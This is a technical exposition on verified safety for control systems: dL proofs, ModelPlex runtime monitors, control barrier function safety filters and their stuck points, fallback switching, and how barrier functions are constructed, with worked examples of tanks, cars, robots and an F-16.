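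The safety proof establishes that every permitted command is safe, but it takes a separate argument to show that a permitted command always exists. For a control barrier function, this second property is part of the definition. The safety proof doesn't guarantee it because a box formula is true if the program has no runs. Suppose that, in the earlier example where rain adds 1.2 litres per second, the engineer lowers the upper bound in the test to (m − x)/ε − 1.2. The safety formula is still provable. But once less than 0.2ε litres of room remain, no flow of −1 or more passes the test, so the model has no further runs, while the real tank overflows. For the original tank, it is easy to check that a permitted command always exists, because zero flow always passes the test.

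### What a monitor has to check

The safety formula is a theorem about a program, and a real machine may behave differently. Platzer's *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation* considers how to monitor each part of such a theorem. The precondition is easy to check if the relevant quantities are measurable, and the system should stay off if the precondition is false. The safety condition is useless as an alarm because by the time it fails, it is too late to prevent the violation. A monitor can check each control decision and override any that fail. The physics can't be read from source code, so a monitor has to observe the plant and compare its behavior with the model.

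Monitoring the loop invariant J is not enough, because J describes what stays true while the model runs and does not restrict what a real controller may command or how a real plant may respond. For the tank, J is the same formula as the safety condition, so monitoring it gains nothing. For the two cars, J is stronger than the safety condition, but the check still comes too late. If J only just holds when the rear car's controller decides to accelerate, the check passes, but J has failed by the next check. The proof then no longer applies, because it assumes J at the start of every cycle.

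The proof applies to a real system if the system reaches only states that the model could have reached. A controller that fills the tank at half the permitted rate meets this requirement, as does one that decides more often than every ε seconds, but one that decides less often does not. Engineers cannot prove in advance that a real system meets the requirement, because they never have an exact description of the system. They can check each pair of successive measurements against the model during operation.

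### Turning the check into arithmetic

Write x, f and t for the earlier values and x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ for the later ones. Could the model have moved from the earlier state to the later one? The diamond operator expresses exactly this:

⟨α*⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

The formula is true if at least one run of the model starts at the earlier values and ends at the later ones. It would be a perfect monitor, but a control computer cannot quickly evaluate its loop, arbitrary choice and differential equation. ModelPlex therefore simplifies it offline, using proof rules that replace each formula with an equivalent one or a stricter one that implies it.

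For the tank, the loop goes first. One cycle is a special case of any number of cycles, so ⟨α⟩ can replace ⟨α*⟩. This makes the monitor stricter, because the later values must now be reachable in a single cycle. Next, the arbitrary choice becomes "there is an f" (written ∃f), and the test becomes a condition on that f:

∃f ( −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ ⟨plant⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺) )

The solution of the differential equation then replaces the remaining program. There must be a duration T ≥ 0 such that

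x + fT = x⁺, f = f⁺ and T = t⁺,

and at every time s from 0 to T, x + fs ≥ 0 and s ≤ ε.

The equations f = f⁺ and T = t⁺ identify both unknowns, so the measured values can take their place. Quantifier elimination removes the phrase "at every time s". The level moves in a straight line, so it stays non-negative throughout if it is non-negative at both ends. The result is the tank's monitor:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε
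x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺
x ≥ 0 and x + f⁺t⁺ ≥ 0
0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

Suppose a tank has m = 10 litres and ε = 0.5 seconds. The level is 9 litres and the controller commands an inflow of 1 litre per second, which is below the bound of 2. After half a second, the level should be 9.5 litres. If the inlet valve has jammed shut, the sensor still reads 9 and the equation for x⁺ fails. If the controller takes 0.7 seconds to run again, the condition on t⁺ fails, even though the tank has not overflowed. In practice, the model also needs some tolerance, because sensor noise alone would violate an exact equation.

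The derivation is in effect an attempt to prove the diamond formula offline. The attempt fails because the formula is not true for all possible new values. The conditions on those values remain unproved, and ModelPlex collects them as the monitor. When measurements satisfy these conditions at runtime, they complete the proof for that step. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex as a proof about the real system that combines the offline safety proof with proofs the monitors supply online.

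Mitsch and Platzer point out that it is easy to make mistakes when writing the tank's monitor by hand. An engineer might translate the assignment t := 0 into the condition t⁺ = 0, which is wrong because the clock keeps running while the water flows. The engineer might also check x ≥ 0 only at the end of a cycle and not at the beginning.

Deciding whether an arithmetic formula holds for all values can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the formula's size, but this is done offline. At runtime, the monitor only evaluates a formula for given numbers, which takes time proportional to the formula's length. Rounding errors could still produce a wrong verdict, so Mitsch and Platzer use interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. The monitor then accepts only if the condition holds across the whole range. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic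 Logic* extends the chain of proofs from such interval formulas down to machine code.

### Controller, model and prediction monitors

The tank's formula checks the command and the physics together, after the fact. A guard also has to judge a command before it takes effect. Mitsch and Platzer therefore derive three monitors from the same verified model:

| Monitor | What it compares | When it runs | What a pass guarantees |
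|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | the proposed command with the commands that the model permits in the measured state | after the controller, before the actuators | the safety proof covers the command |
| Model | the latest measurement with the previous one | at the start of each cycle, before the controller | the measured state is safe and satisfies J, if all earlier checks passed too |
| Prediction | J with every state the command could lead to, given a bounded model error | after the controller, before the actuators | J holds until the next decision, if the error stays within its bound |

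ModelPlex skips the differential equation when deriving the controller monitor. It can do this because the equation may run for zero time, provided that its evolution domain holds at the start. For the tank, the main remaining condition is the bound on the flow. A rejected command has had no physical effect yet, so the guard can discard it and use the fallback. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) classifies such violations as recoverable for this reason. The guarantee requires J to hold in the measured state, which the model monitor has to confirm.

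The model monitor detects problems that cannot be found by inspecting commands, such as a leak, a jammed valve or a missed deadline. In a tank simulation by Mitsch and Platzer, it detected an unexpected inflow that the controller monitor could not. The basic barrier function filter evaluates its constraint anew at each measured state, without checking whether the plant has moved as the model predicted.

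But the model monitor reports a deviation only after it has happened, when the system may already be unsafe. The prediction monitor exists to close this gap. Its formula puts a box inside the diamond: the model must permit the command, and every behaviour of a disturbed plant must preserve J for the next ε seconds. Suppose the tank's actual flow can differ from the commanded one by up to δ litres per second. The level after ε seconds is then at most x + (f + δ)ε, and the upper bound on the flow tightens to

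f ≤ (m − x)/ε − δ

With 9.8 litres in the ten-litre tank and δ = 0.05, the largest permitted inflow drops from 0.4 to 0.35 litres per second. No monitor can offer this guarantee without a bound on the error, because the plant's state could change by any amount between two measurements.

### A monitor with two branches

The tank's controller has only one mode, but Strauss and Mitsch's model of two cars has two, and its controller monitor shows how ModelPlex handles them. If the gap between the cars is at least a specified safe distance, both may accelerate or brake at any rate within their physical limits. If the gap is smaller, the rear car must brake at no less than a minimum rate or remain stopped. The safe distance allows for the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates as hard as possible for its whole reaction time while the front car brakes as hard as possible.

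Each path through the model becomes one alternative in the monitor, and a decision passes if it satisfies at least one of them. Strauss and Mitsch tested such a monitor in a simulation in which the rear car's faulty controller kept accelerating when it should have started to brake. The monitor raised an alarm at that point and identified the violated condition. Braking then would have prevented the collision that followed.

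They also used the diamond operator to check that the rule is not needlessly strict. Under the same worst-case assumptions, if the initial gap is shorter than the safe distance by any amount, some run of the model ends in a collision. A safety proof alone does not guarantee this result for other models, because it can also succeed when the envelope is far too restrictive.

### The case studies

Mitsch and Platzer applied ModelPlex to the tank and to four earlier verification projects: adaptive cruise control, a car that obeys variable speed limits, the European Train Control System, and a ground robot that avoids obstacles. The table lists the size of each safety proof, the number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators in the controller monitor, and the time needed to synthesise that monitor.

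| Case study | Steps in safety proof | Operators in controller monitor | Synthesis by search (s) | Synthesis by forward chase (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 38 | 12 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Cruise control | 969 | 78 | 22.9 | 3.3 |
| Speed limit | 410 | 163 | 30.4 | 2.1 |
| Train control | 193 | 153 | – | – |
| Robot | 3,350 | 108 | 72.1 | 23.4 |

The times are averages over 20 runs on a 2.4 GHz Intel Core i7, presumably in seconds, though the paper's table gives no unit. The search method repeatedly looks for the next part of the formula to simplify, while the forward chase continues without searching. This makes the chase about 14 times faster for the speed limit model.

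The longest monitor has only 163 operators, which is trivial work for an embedded processor. A monitor's length also depends little on how difficult the safety proof is. The robot's proof is about eight times as long as the speed limit model's, yet its monitor is a third shorter. A monitor reflects the conditions and branches in the model, whereas the proof must also cover the motion and its arithmetic.

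The synthesis times do not include the safety proofs, which came from the earlier projects and which Mitsch and Platzer did not repeat in KeYmaera X. The step counts also do not measure how long a person needed to find a suitable model and invariant, which is the harder part of the work.

Automatic synthesis needed a new method because the previous prover, KeYmaera 3, split the derivation into many branches that repeated similar conditions and relied on Mathematica to simplify the result. Mathematica produced no proof, so the prover had to check the simplified monitor again. The checks for cruise control and the robot each took more than 1,000 seconds. Even after simplification, the speed limit monitor had 2,452 operators. KeYmaera X instead rewrites parts of a single formula in place and constructs the proof of correctness as it does so. The train control monitor in the table still came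 from KeYmaera 3.

### Limits in 2016 and the tool today

In 2016, automation was mostly limited to controller monitors. KeYmaera X produced no prediction monitors and only one model monitor, for the tank, which had 58 operators. KeYmaera 3 produced a prediction monitor for the tank, but a person had to carry out 31 of the 135 proof steps. Its model monitors had 1,111 operators for cruise control and 19,850 for the speed limit.

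The main obstacle was the differential equation, because a model monitor has to relate two measurements of a moving system and the method did this by inserting the equation's solution. Mitsch and Platzer prove that synthesis always succeeds if the controller and plant contain no inner loops, the differential equations are solvable and, for prediction monitors, the disturbance has a constant additive bound. "Solvable" here means that the solution can be written in ordinary arithmetic. This includes a car with constant acceleration a, whose position after t seconds is x + vt + at²/2, but not a robot driving along an arc, whose position involves sines and cosines. The robot in the case studies has a controller monitor only because deriving one does not involve the differential equation.

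Later versions relaxed this restriction. KeYmaera X's *Older News* records a more general solver for equations inside diamonds in 2017. In 2019 the solver gained support for all nilpotent linear systems, whose solutions are polynomials in time. The current programming reference, KeYmaera X's *object ModelPlex extends ModelPlexTrait with Logging*, also lists a function for nonlinear equations. The function replaces the equation with its evolution domain and the *differential invariants* from the safety proof, which are properties that the motion preserves.

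An example from Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, illustrates why this helps. A particle circles the origin and may spiral inwards:

x' = ux + y
y' = −x + uy

The controller may choose any u ≤ 0. The solution contains sines, cosines and exponentials, but the squared distance from the origin, x² + y², changes at the rate 2u(x² + y²), which is never positive. This is enough to prove that the particle stays inside a disc, and a monitor can check it with a few multiplications. Because the monitor tests only what the safety proof uses, it accepts harmless deviations that a comparison with the exact trajectory would reject, such as a particle circling the wrong way.

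The same reference describes a "sandbox" function that wraps an unverified controller in monitor checks, adds a fallback and returns a safety formula for the combination, with instructions for proving it. It offers only controller and model monitors, with no ready-made prediction monitor. It also labels one step of an alternative method, Euler approximation, as unsound. Engineers can export monitors as C or Python code, and the C version identifies which condition failed. LS-Lab (2025) released version 5.1.2 of the prover in July 2025.

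Ishii applied this version to the steering and speed controller of Autoware, an open-source platform for autonomous driving, but still had to do much of the work manually. Ishii started from an existing verified model of a robot that drives to waypoints. Its proofs depended on proof procedures that recent releases no longer offer, so Ishii proved the properties again from scratch. The monitor follows ModelPlex in principle, but Ishii wrote it by hand and ran it only on recorded simulations, leaving online enforcement to future work.

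The simulations covered 163 routes on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, and Ishii divided each drive into overlapping stretches that each ended at a waypoint. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second, the car met every monitored condition and reached the waypoint in 84 per cent of the stretches in a simple simulator and 77 per cent in a more detailed one. In the remaining stretches, the car violated either the proof's starting condition or a later one, so the proof did not apply. At all tolerances tested, the car reached the waypoint whenever it met every condition.

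## Correcting a command compared with replacing it

A filter corrects a failing command, whereas a monitor replaces it, and the results can differ widely even when both enforce the same bound. In the earlier example of a half-full tank with m = 1 litre, a filter with α = 0.5 per second cuts a proposed inflow of 0.8 litres per second to 0.25. With a sampling period of ε = 2 seconds, the monitor's bound (m − x)/ε is also 0.25. The controller proposes 0.8 at every decision.

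With the filter, the level reaches 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1 litre after one period. The tank is then full, and the filter reduces the inflow to zero from then on. The monitor rejects 0.8 and closes both valves. Two seconds later it measures the same level and rejects the same proposal again, so the level stays at 0.5 for as long as the controller proposes 0.8. If the controller had proposed 0.2, both guards would have passed the command unchanged, and the level would have risen to 0.9.

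### Exchanging the parts

Whether to correct or replace a command is a design choice. The safety proof covers every flow that passes the monitor's test, so a filter can use that test as its constraint and send the passing flow nearest to the command. If the command is 0.8, the filter minimises (f − 0.8)² subject to −1 ≤ f ≤ 0.25 and sends 0.25.

The difficulty is that a monitor's formula need not be linear in the command. Suppose a car with speed v must be able to stop within a distance d, after accelerating at a rate a for ε seconds and then braking at a rate b. The condition is

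vε + aε²/2 + (v + aε)²/(2b) ≤ d

The acceleration a appears squared, so this constraint no longer fits a quadratic program. With a single input, the permitted values still form an interval, and the guard can move the command to the nearest end. With several inputs, or with alternatives joined by "or", the permitted commands may form separate regions, and the nearest permitted command is harder to find. The solver doesn't have to be verified, because the guard can evaluate the monitor's formula on the solver's answer and use the fallback if the answer fails.

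A barrier function h can also serve as the switching test in a Simplex architecture. In a version that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the guard passes a command if h is non-negative in the state that the command would produce at the next step. The safe set for a switch must be invariant under its single backup controller, so it may be smaller than the set for a filter, which only has to be control invariant.

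### What the smallest correction leaves out

A filter measures a correction by its size, but corrections of equal size can harm the task to different degrees. Suppose a controller proposes (1, 1) for two actuators, and safety requires u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1. The nearest safe command is (0.5, 0.5). If squared error in the first actuator does nine times as much harm as squared error in the second, the total harm is 9 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. The command (0.9, 0.1) is further from the proposal, but its total harm is only 0.9.

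Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, derive such weights from an action-value function, which estimates the long-run reward of giving a command now. Their filter penalises changes to the command most in the directions where this function curves most sharply. The constraint, and therefore the safety guarantee, stays the same. If the function is exactly quadratic in the command and the controller proposes the command that maximises it, the weighted filter finds the safe command with the highest value. In other cases, Lin and Xu bound the loss in value. They also prove that the weighted correction is at least as good as the ordinary one if the curvature is strong and changes slowly, and the required correction is large enough. In their quadrotor simulations, the weighted filter stayed safe and lost less value than the ordinary one. It still corrects one command at a time,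 so it accounts for later effects only as accurately as the action-value function estimates them.

### A robot stuck behind an obstacle

A filter can also keep a robot from finishing its task. For example, suppose a robot on a flat floor is commanded by velocity and its goal is the origin. A round obstacle of radius 1.5 is centred at (0, 3). From any position (x₁, x₂), the controller proposes the velocity (−x₁, −x₂), which points straight at the goal.

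At (0, 4.5) the robot touches the far side of the obstacle, and the proposed velocity is (0, −4.5), directly into it. Since h is zero there, the barrier condition rules out any inward motion. The nearest permitted velocity is zero, so the robot stops. Because its position no longer changes, the proposed velocity doesn't either, and the robot stays there.

This stuck point does little harm, because a robot slightly to one side of it slides around the obstacle and reaches the goal. A controller that corrects sideways errors more strongly, such as (−6x₁, −x₂), also reaches the goal from everywhere when there is no obstacle. But to get around the obstacle, the robot must move away from the line x₁ = 0, and this controller pulls it back. From any point on the surface within about 66 degrees of the top, the robot slides back to (0, 4.5). The stuck point is now a *stable equilibrium*, a resting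 point to which the system returns after a small disturbance. For this obstacle, the stuck point becomes stable when the sideways weight, here 6, exceeds 3.

In *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) simulated this obstacle with weights of 6 and 1, using the program that includes the goal as a soft constraint. Even a robot that started at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, ended at the stuck point.

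They also prove a sufficient condition for stability, an inequality between the curvatures of the goal function V and of h at the stuck point. The inequality must hold in every direction. Their example satisfies it along the obstacle's surface but not at right angles to the surface, so the theorem does not strictly cover the example. Stability here depends on the motion along the surface, which leads back to the stuck point, as in the simulation.

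As a remedy, Reis and colleagues let the program rotate V about the goal while the robot moves. An extra constraint keeps the directions of steepest change of V and h from lining up near the obstacle. For systems whose input matrix has full rank, and under conditions on V and h, they prove that no resting points remain on the edge of the safe set. In simulation, the robots reached the goal, although the theorem does not guarantee this for every starting point. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates all possible resting points under such programs for general control-affine systems and proposes a different modification.

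### When a filter creates stuck points

Programs with a soft goal can leave the system at rest inside the safe set as well as on its edge. In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) study the pure filter, which only corrects a separate controller. They assume that this controller would bring the system to its goal from every state, that the goal lies inside the safe set, and that the actuators have no limits.

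Under these assumptions, new resting points can occur only on the edge of the safe set. Whenever the filter changes a command, it satisfies the barrier condition with equality, so h' = −α(h). At a resting point h' is zero, so h is zero too. For a given safe set, the location of these points does not depend on the choice of h or α. Retuning α therefore cannot remove them, but changing the controller or the actuator weighting sometimes can.

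When an obstacle is bounded, a continuous controller always leaves some starting points from which the robot never arrives. Among robots that approach the obstacle head-on, some pass on the left and others on the right, and the controller cannot separate the two groups without leaving such points. For systems with two state variables and one bounded obstacle, Mestres and colleagues prove that, outside degenerate cases, the number of stuck points is odd, with one more unstable point than stable points. The robot above fits this result, with one unstable point under the first controller and two unstable points and one stable point under the second. The best possible outcome is a single unstable point, which traps only a vanishingly small share of starting positions.

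Stable stuck points can occur even in a convex safe set with no obstacles. In one example, the robot must stay inside a disc of radius √10 centred at (0, 2), and the controller steers it towards the origin along curved paths that may leave the disc. At (3, 3), on the edge, the controller commands the velocity (9, 3), which points straight out of the disc, so the filter stops the robot. In another example, with a nonconvex obstacle, a stable stuck point exists under every linear controller that would otherwise bring the robot to the goal.

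### Cycles and runaway states

The filtered system can also keep moving without ever reaching its target. With two state variables and a finite number of obstacles, Mestres and colleagues rule out *limit cycles*, closed paths that the system repeats forever, provided α is a constant and large enough. They also give a counterexample with three state variables, in which the obstacle is a ball of radius 1 centred at (2, 0, 0) and the controller drives the state in a spiral towards the origin. One trajectory circles forever on the far side of the ball, whatever h and α the designer uses for this safe set. The cycle is unstable, since nearby trajectories on the surface move away from it, either to a stuck point or around the ball.

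In other systems, the state grows without bound. Suppose a cart has position x and velocity v, its motor sets the acceleration, and the safety requirement is v ≥ x − 1. If the motor has no limit, h = v − x + 1 is a valid control barrier function. But a cart at x = 2 must move away from the origin at a speed of at least 1, and this minimum speed rises with x, so its position grows exponentially under any controller that meets the requirement. Mestres and colleagues show that every linear system with fewer inputs than state variables has some safe set with this defect. If the boundary of the safe set is bounded, a large enough constant α ensures that trajectories starting in a given bounded region stay bounded.

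The cart's requirement is contrived, but ordinary requirements can have a similar effect on states that h does not restrict. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, give an example with three state variables:

x₁' = x₂
x₂' = u
x₃' = 3x₁ + x₂ + ax₃

The filter has to keep x₁ non-negative. The input affects only the second derivative of x₁, so the filter uses a version of the barrier condition for that derivative. With the chosen settings, it keeps both x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ non-negative, and hence their sum, 3x₁ + x₂. If a = 1, this implies that x₃' ≥ x₃. Once x₃ is positive, it therefore grows at least as fast as eᵗ under every command the filter permits.

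In the simulation with a = 1, the unfiltered controller brought all three variables to their targets and kept x₁ non-negative throughout. The filter intervened anyway, because x₁ was falling faster than the barrier condition allowed, and x₃ then diverged. With a = −1, the filter changed the command only slightly and the system reached its target.

The relevant property is a *minimum-phase condition*. In classical control theory, a system is minimum phase if holding a chosen output at zero leaves the remaining states stable. A filter only keeps its output h non-negative, so Choi and colleagues ask whether a non-negative signal can stabilise the remaining states. For linear systems with one input, it can do so only if those states are stable on their own. For nonlinear systems, they prove that some permitted commands keep the whole state bounded if h can stabilise the remaining states strongly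 enough and the barrier condition allows h to fall fast enough. The theorem does not cover every permitted command, and it assumes unlimited actuators.

They illustrate this with a pole balanced on a cart, where the filter must keep the pole within 60 degrees of upright. An ordinary filter kept the pole within this limit but let the cart drift away. With a control law designed to stabilise the cart, the cart still drifted when the decay rate in the barrier condition was 2, but stayed in place when it was 10. In a version without drag but with a second actuator, adding a stability condition for the cart to the filter also stopped the drift.

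### Tuning the controller and the filter together

The choice of controller affects where the filtered system gets stuck, so engineers can tune the controller and filter together. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this for linear systems with linear controllers. The method simulates the filtered system from many starting points and penalises trajectories that stay far from the goal. It then adjusts the controller's gains, the constant α and the filter's weighting of the actuators, and repeats.

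They tested the method on a robot that moves in a plane and sets its own velocity. In a disc-shaped safe set, the original design had two stuck points, one of them stable, and the trained design had none. With one round obstacle, training removed the stable stuck point and apparently left an unstable one, as the theory predicts. In a walled area with five elliptical obstacles, the original design had three stable stuck points. After training, only unstable ones remained, and the robot reached the goal from every sampled starting point.

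Chen and colleagues prove that if the initial controller would reach the goal without the filter, every controller produced during training would too. They do not prove that training removes the stuck points of the filtered system. The method also requires permission to change the controller, so it lacks part of the advantage of a guard that works with any controller.

### Abrupt switching and cautious fallbacks

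A monitor with a fallback can also get stuck, even away from the edge of the safe set, as in the half-full tank example. A robot whose fallback is to stop would halt at the first rejected command, even where a filter would have kept its sideways motion and let it slide around the obstacle. It would stay there until the controller proposed a different command.

If the fallback is stronger than a stop, the main drawback may be the sudden change. In an example by Hobbs and colleagues, a car approaches a wall with acceleration and braking both limited to 1, and h = 2d − v² while it moves towards the wall. If the car starts at distance d = 1 with speed v = 1 and its controller keeps proposing full acceleration, a switching guard that looks one step of 0.1 seconds ahead passes the command twice, then applies full braking for one second before it lets the car accelerate again. A continuous filter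 with the same h permits accelerations up to αh/(2v) − 1. With α = 4 per second, the filter's command changes smoothly from full acceleration to about nine-tenths of full braking over 0.9 seconds.

Hobbs and colleagues warn that abrupt switching can wear out actuators, interrupt other equipment and make passengers uncomfortable. They suggest hysteresis, which uses different thresholds for taking control and returning it, or gradually blending the fallback with the proposed command near the edge of the safe set. For the tank, blending the proposed flow of 0.8 with the fallback of zero, while keeping as much of the proposal as is permitted, gives 0.25, the same flow that the filter sends.

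The designer must also decide when to return control to the controller. An *unlatched* guard returns it as soon as the test passes, as the tank's monitor does. A *latched* guard keeps the fallback active until a separate condition holds, such as a fixed time having passed, the system reaching a particular configuration, or a human operator giving approval. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system is latched and holds its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Latching avoids rapid switching but keeps the controller inactive for longer.

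A fallback also has to suit the machine. A ground vehicle can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft needs a safe path to keep flying, such as a circle. A simple fallback is easier to verify and understand, though it may interrupt the task more than necessary. The developers of the F-16 system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

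### Proving that the task gets done

Neither safety guarantee implies progress, since a tank that stays half full forever satisfies both. In a filter, the designer can make the goal a hard constraint instead of a soft one, but the optimization problem may then have no solution. Choi and colleagues show that, under the conditions of their boundedness theorem, there is a function V for which the goal and barrier conditions are always compatible.

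In dL, the diamond operator can express that progress is possible. For the half-full tank, the formula

⟨(ctrl; plant)*⟩ x ≥ 0.95

means that some sequence of permitted flows raises the level to at least 0.95 litres. It is true, because one full period at 0.25 fills the tank. A proof of it shows that the control envelope leaves room for the task. It does not show that a particular controller will ever choose those flows, or that the fallback will.

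To guarantee progress on every run, the envelope has to exclude idling. Suppose the test also requires at least half of the largest permitted flow:

(m − x)/(2ε) ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

As long as the level is below 0.95, at least 0.05 litres of room remain, so the flow is at least 0.05/4 = 0.0125 litres per second. From 0.5 litres, the level therefore reaches 0.95 within 36 seconds. With a clock T that starts at zero and never resets, this becomes a box formula:

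[(ctrl; plant)*](T ≥ 36 → x ≥ 0.95)

An engineer can prove it by induction, like the safety formula. Some flow always passes the new test, so the model always has a permitted command until the time is up. Zero flow no longer passes unless the tank is full, so closing the valves cannot be the fallback. The new fallback has to fill the tank, for example at three-quarters of the largest permitted flow. It would also override a controller that had a good reason to wait.

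## Finding a barrier function that the actuators can honour

Both kinds of guard rely on a certificate found beforehand. Safety requirements often limit position, such as how close a robot may get to a wall, but motors and brakes change speed. The function that expresses the requirement is therefore rarely a valid control barrier function, and the designer has to find another whose condition the actuators can always meet.

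### A car approaching a wall

Consider a car at distance d from a wall, driving towards it at speed v. The controller chooses the acceleration u, and the brakes can slow the car at a rate of at most B:

d' = −v
v' = u, with u ≥ −B

The requirement is d ≥ 0, so the obvious candidate is h = d. Its derivative, h' = −v, does not contain the input u. The barrier condition becomes v ≤ αd, and no command can change whether the present speed meets it. The input appears only in the second derivative, h'' = −u, so h has *relative degree* two.

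A better candidate subtracts the distance that the car needs to stop. Under full braking the car stops after v/B seconds and covers v²/(2B) metres, which gives

h = d − v²/(2B)
h' = −v − vu/B

With u = −B the two terms cancel and h' = 0. Since −α(h) is never positive inside the safe set, full braking always satisfies the barrier condition there, and h is valid for every choice of α. For a moving car and a constant α, the condition is

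u ≤ B(αh/v − 1)

Suppose B is 5 m/s², α is 1 per second and the speed is 10 m/s. The stopping distance is then 10 metres. At 30 metres from the wall, h is 20 and the car may accelerate at up to 5 m/s². At 12 metres, h is 2 and the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more. At 10 metres, h is 0 and the car must brake at the full 5 m/s².

With this barrier, if an error pushes h below zero, no admissible command can raise it again. The definition in *Using Finite-Time Control to Synthesize Dynamic Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) excludes such cases by requiring a strict inequality. A designer can gain some margin by calculating the stopping distance for weaker brakes than the car has. If the formula assumes braking at 4 m/s² and the car can brake at 5 m/s², full braking makes h rise at a quarter of the car's speed.

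Rearranging h ≥ 0 gives v² ≤ 2Bd, which is the loop invariant of the usual dL proof for a braking vehicle. Both methods also use the same calculation to show that braking preserves this bound, since v² − 2Bd changes at the rate −2Bv + 2Bv = 0. Both need a formula for the stopping distance, which neither the quadratic program nor the proof rules supply. For most machines, nobody has such a formula. According to *State-action control barrier functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2023), designers mostly rely on hand-crafted candidates, which can be unsafe or far too cautious.

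### Differentiating until the input appears

One way to proceed is to keep the obvious h and place conditions on its derivatives as well. For relative degree two, the designer defines

ψ = h' + α₁(h)

and the filter enforces ψ' ≥ −α₂(ψ), which does contain the input. If ψ starts non-negative, it stays so. Then h' ≥ −α₁(h) holds throughout, and h stays non-negative too. For higher relative degrees, the designer repeats the step. Ames and colleagues describe the version with constants α₁ and α₂, called an *exponential* control barrier function, which they used for the stepping-stone barriers of the robot DURUS. A *high-order* control barrier function also allows nonlinear functions in their place.

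For the car, with constants, ψ = α₁d − v, and the filter enforces

u ≤ α₁α₂d − (α₁ + α₂)v

The designer needs only the model, the requirement and a few constants, so the number of state variables is no obstacle. But the construction guarantees safety only if the actuators can satisfy the condition. At the edge, where v = α₁d, the car has to brake at α₁v. With α₁ = 1 per second, a car 20 metres from the wall at 20 m/s would have to brake at 20 m/s², four times the maximum its brakes can achieve.

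A smaller α₁ avoids this but keeps the car farther from the wall than necessary. If the top speed is 30 m/s, braking at α₁v stays within 5 m/s² only if α₁ is at most 1/6. The car must then keep a distance of at least six seconds times its speed, which is 180 metres at 30 m/s and 60 metres at 10 m/s, although it can stop in 90 and 10 metres respectively. α₁ also has a lower limit, because ψ must be non-negative at the start. A car that starts 100 metres from the wall at 30 m/s needs α₁ ≥ 0.3, and the condition may then require braking at 9 m/s². No constant α₁ works for this car, even though it can stop 10 metres before the wall.

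A nonlinear α₁ can remove the waste. With α₁(d) = √(2Bd), the requirement ψ ≥ 0 becomes v² ≤ 2Bd, which is the braking barrier again. This square root has infinite slope at d = 0, so it does not meet Panja's definition, which requires differentiable functions. More importantly, a designer who can write down this α₁ already knows the stopping distance. In *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023) count input limits and high relative degree among the main obstacles to finding valid barriers, and generalise the high-order form to *input-constrained* control barrier functions.

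### Simulating a fallback

The braking barrier h = d − v²/(2B) is also the car's smallest future distance from the wall if it brakes fully from now on. Ames and colleagues generalise this. The designer chooses a function ρ that is non-negative wherever the requirement holds, and a manoeuvre β, such as braking or swerving. Then h(x) is the smallest value of ρ along the trajectory that β produces from x.

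Under β, this h can never fall, because it is a minimum over the rest of the trajectory, and dropping the states already passed cannot lower that minimum. The manoeuvre therefore always satisfies the barrier condition, and it respects the actuator limits if the designer chose it to. The theorem also requires some smoothness and a single state at which the minimum occurs. The designer need not prove in advance that β is safe, because a poor manoeuvre only gives a small safe set. Braking at half strength, for example, gives h = d − v²/B, which requires twice the necessary distance.

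A computer can't simulate an infinite future, so practical versions simulate only the next T seconds. A *backup control barrier function* relies on a small set that the designer knows to be invariant. It treats a state as recoverable if the backup trajectory meets the requirement for T seconds and ends in this set. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) uses a construction of this kind for the VISTA F-16, a research jet, and blends the backup command with that of a human or AI pilot as the state nears the edge of the safe set. For the car, the small set can be the states in which it is stopped in front of the wall. If T is 4 seconds, a car travelling faster than 20 m/s can't stop within that time, so the filter would treat it as unsafe at any distance from the wall.

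A *policy control barrier function* does not need the small set. Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025) prove in *Safety on the Fly* that the finite simulation gives a valid barrier if it always lasts beyond the worst moment of the manoeuvre. A simulation that is too short can make unsafe states look safe. For example, a car braking from 30 m/s covers 80 metres in four seconds but needs 90 to stop. At 85 metres from a wall, a four-second simulation shows 5 metres to spare, but the car can no longer avoid hitting it. Knoedler and colleagues saw the same effect with a simulated Segway. A five-second horizon overestimated the safe set and let the Segway exceed its limits, ten seconds gave a close approximation, and thirty seconds made no visible difference.

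The filter also needs the gradient of h, which is easy to get wrong. The derivative of the stopping distance with respect to speed is the stopping time, v/B. If the program takes the minimum over simulated states 0.1 seconds apart, the derivative it calculates jumps from one multiple of 0.1 seconds to the next. Knoedler and colleagues fit a smooth cubic curve through the simulated values. This removes the error for constant braking and otherwise leaves a gradient error that shrinks with the cube of the time step.

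The computing time for this method depends mainly on the simulation, which remains manageable with many state variables. Knoedler and colleagues applied the method to an F-16 model with 16 state variables and three inputs and report that a laptop could run it in real time. The quadratic program stays as small as before, however long the horizon is.

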